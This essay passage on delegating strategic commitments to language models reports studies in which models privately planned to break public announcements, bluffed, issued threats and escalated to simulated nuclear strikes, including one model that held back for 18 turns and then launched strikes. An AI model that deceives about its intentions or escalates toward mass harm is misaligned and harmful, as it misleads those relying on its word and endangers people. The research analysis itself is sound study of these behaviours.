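### A rule and a machine that deliberates

A car with no steering wheel and a car that always brakes both follow a fixed rule. A language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to text, instead reads a description of the situation for each decision and generates an answer, often after writing out its reasoning. Its answer can depend on how much time is left, what the opponent has said and how the question is worded.

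Putting such a model in charge may commit its owner without committing the model. If Anna lets a language model steer and has no way to take back control, she can no longer decide whether to swerve, but the model still can. As with the autopilot whose off switch might fail, Ben's best choice depends on the chance that the model will hold its course. He may be able to change that chance by sending the model a message, which would have no effect on a car without a steering wheel.

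Whether a model keeps to what it has announced seems to depend heavily on the game. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six repeated games in groups. In every round, each model privately wrote what it intended to do, made a public announcement, and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break almost all its announcements in another. When the models broke their word, they had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, they had privately planned to break more than 90 percent of the announcements they broke.

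Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no penalty and bind nobody. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A model that treats another's announcement as a commitment can therefore lose repeatedly to one that does not. Two owners who delegate to different companies' models cannot assume that both models treat promises the same way.

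### Twenty-one simulated crises

In February 2026 Payne published a much longer test, in which language models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides acted at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only on the following turn. Actions at the nuclear levels also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being turned into more extreme ones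 by accident.

GPT-5.2 and Claude did roughly what they had announced about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude matched its announcements in 84 percent of its low-level actions, but once it reached the middle levels, where nuclear weapons come in, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Gemini often described its unpredictability as an asset, much as Kahn recommended, but it won only four of its twelve games against other models. It may partly have been playing a role, because the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

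The models issued 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn in 77 cases (27 percent) and held its position or escalated in the other 208. Payne concludes that threats more often provoked escalation than compliance, but these figures do not separate opponents who escalated from those who held their position. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out, so the 27 percent figure mostly reflects one model's threats. A fair test of whether threats worked would compare that figure with how often opponents de-escalated when they had not been threatened.

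The rules of the simulation may explain part of this result. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until either side had used a nuclear weapon. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, so a model, unlike a driver in a crash, could launch devastating strikes and still win. These rules make it less surprising that no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. The closest any model came was returning its forces to their starting positions.

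Payne also argues that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But there is very little evidence for this claim. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, yet they played all 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Two copies of Gemini, which did not trust each other, crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 1. These three games suggest that what an opponent has committed to do matters more than how credible it is, since a driver who credibly promises to swerve gives the other a reason to go straight.

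GPT-5.2 had that problem in the games without a deadline. It usually said it would hold back and then did, and it lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a known final turn, it won six of eight and used nuclear weapons in every one. In one game it held back for 18 turns. Gemini, which had learned to expect bluffing, predicted a large conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 instead ordered multiple nuclear strikes, and a simulated accident turned them into all-out war.

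The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, some describing a threat to the country's survival, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Nobody watching GPT-5.2's first 18 turns could have inferred a rule that predicted the nineteenth. A fixed program can also contain a hidden condition, but anyone allowed to inspect the program could look for it. Even a language model's owner may learn of such a condition only when it is met.

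### Asking the same question five times

Newer versions have already replaced Payne's three models, as he expected. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested a wider range of models, eight in all, from American and Chinese companies. Specialists wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each model every prompt five times.

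About half the scenarios concerned escalation in a crisis. The model had to recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Recommendations to use nuclear weapons made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

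The models' behavior in the benchmark looks far more restrained than in Payne's simulation, where 95 percent of games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so newer models cannot fully explain the difference. Payne's game gave models many turns to escalate and rewarded them for it, whereas the benchmark calls for one recommendation and has no winner. Neither study had human players for comparison. In an earlier US–China war game without nuclear options, which Jensen and colleagues cite, models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

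Jensen and colleagues' results on consistency bear most directly on commitment. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with rates ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek to 72 percent for Gemini. For 24 percent of prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation came from the test itself, which shuffled the order of the options and left on the randomness that models normally use to choose words. An owner could turn that randomness off, and the model would then usually give the same answer to exactly the same text.

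The models' choices depended partly on the text of the scenario. They chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. When added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2, but five of the eight models showed no significant change.

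*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in a model's training data can strengthen its restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues, the paper found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. A government that translated its instructions could therefore unintentionally change the strength of its threat.

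An owner who wanted a language model to behave more like a fixed rule could freeze its version and instructions, turn off the randomness in its output and block messages from the opponent. The model's decisions would then be repeatable, but nobody would have written down what it would do in each situation. The owner would have to find out by testing it on as many imagined crises as possible. An opponent who obtained a copy could run the same tests and look for a crisis in which the model gives way.
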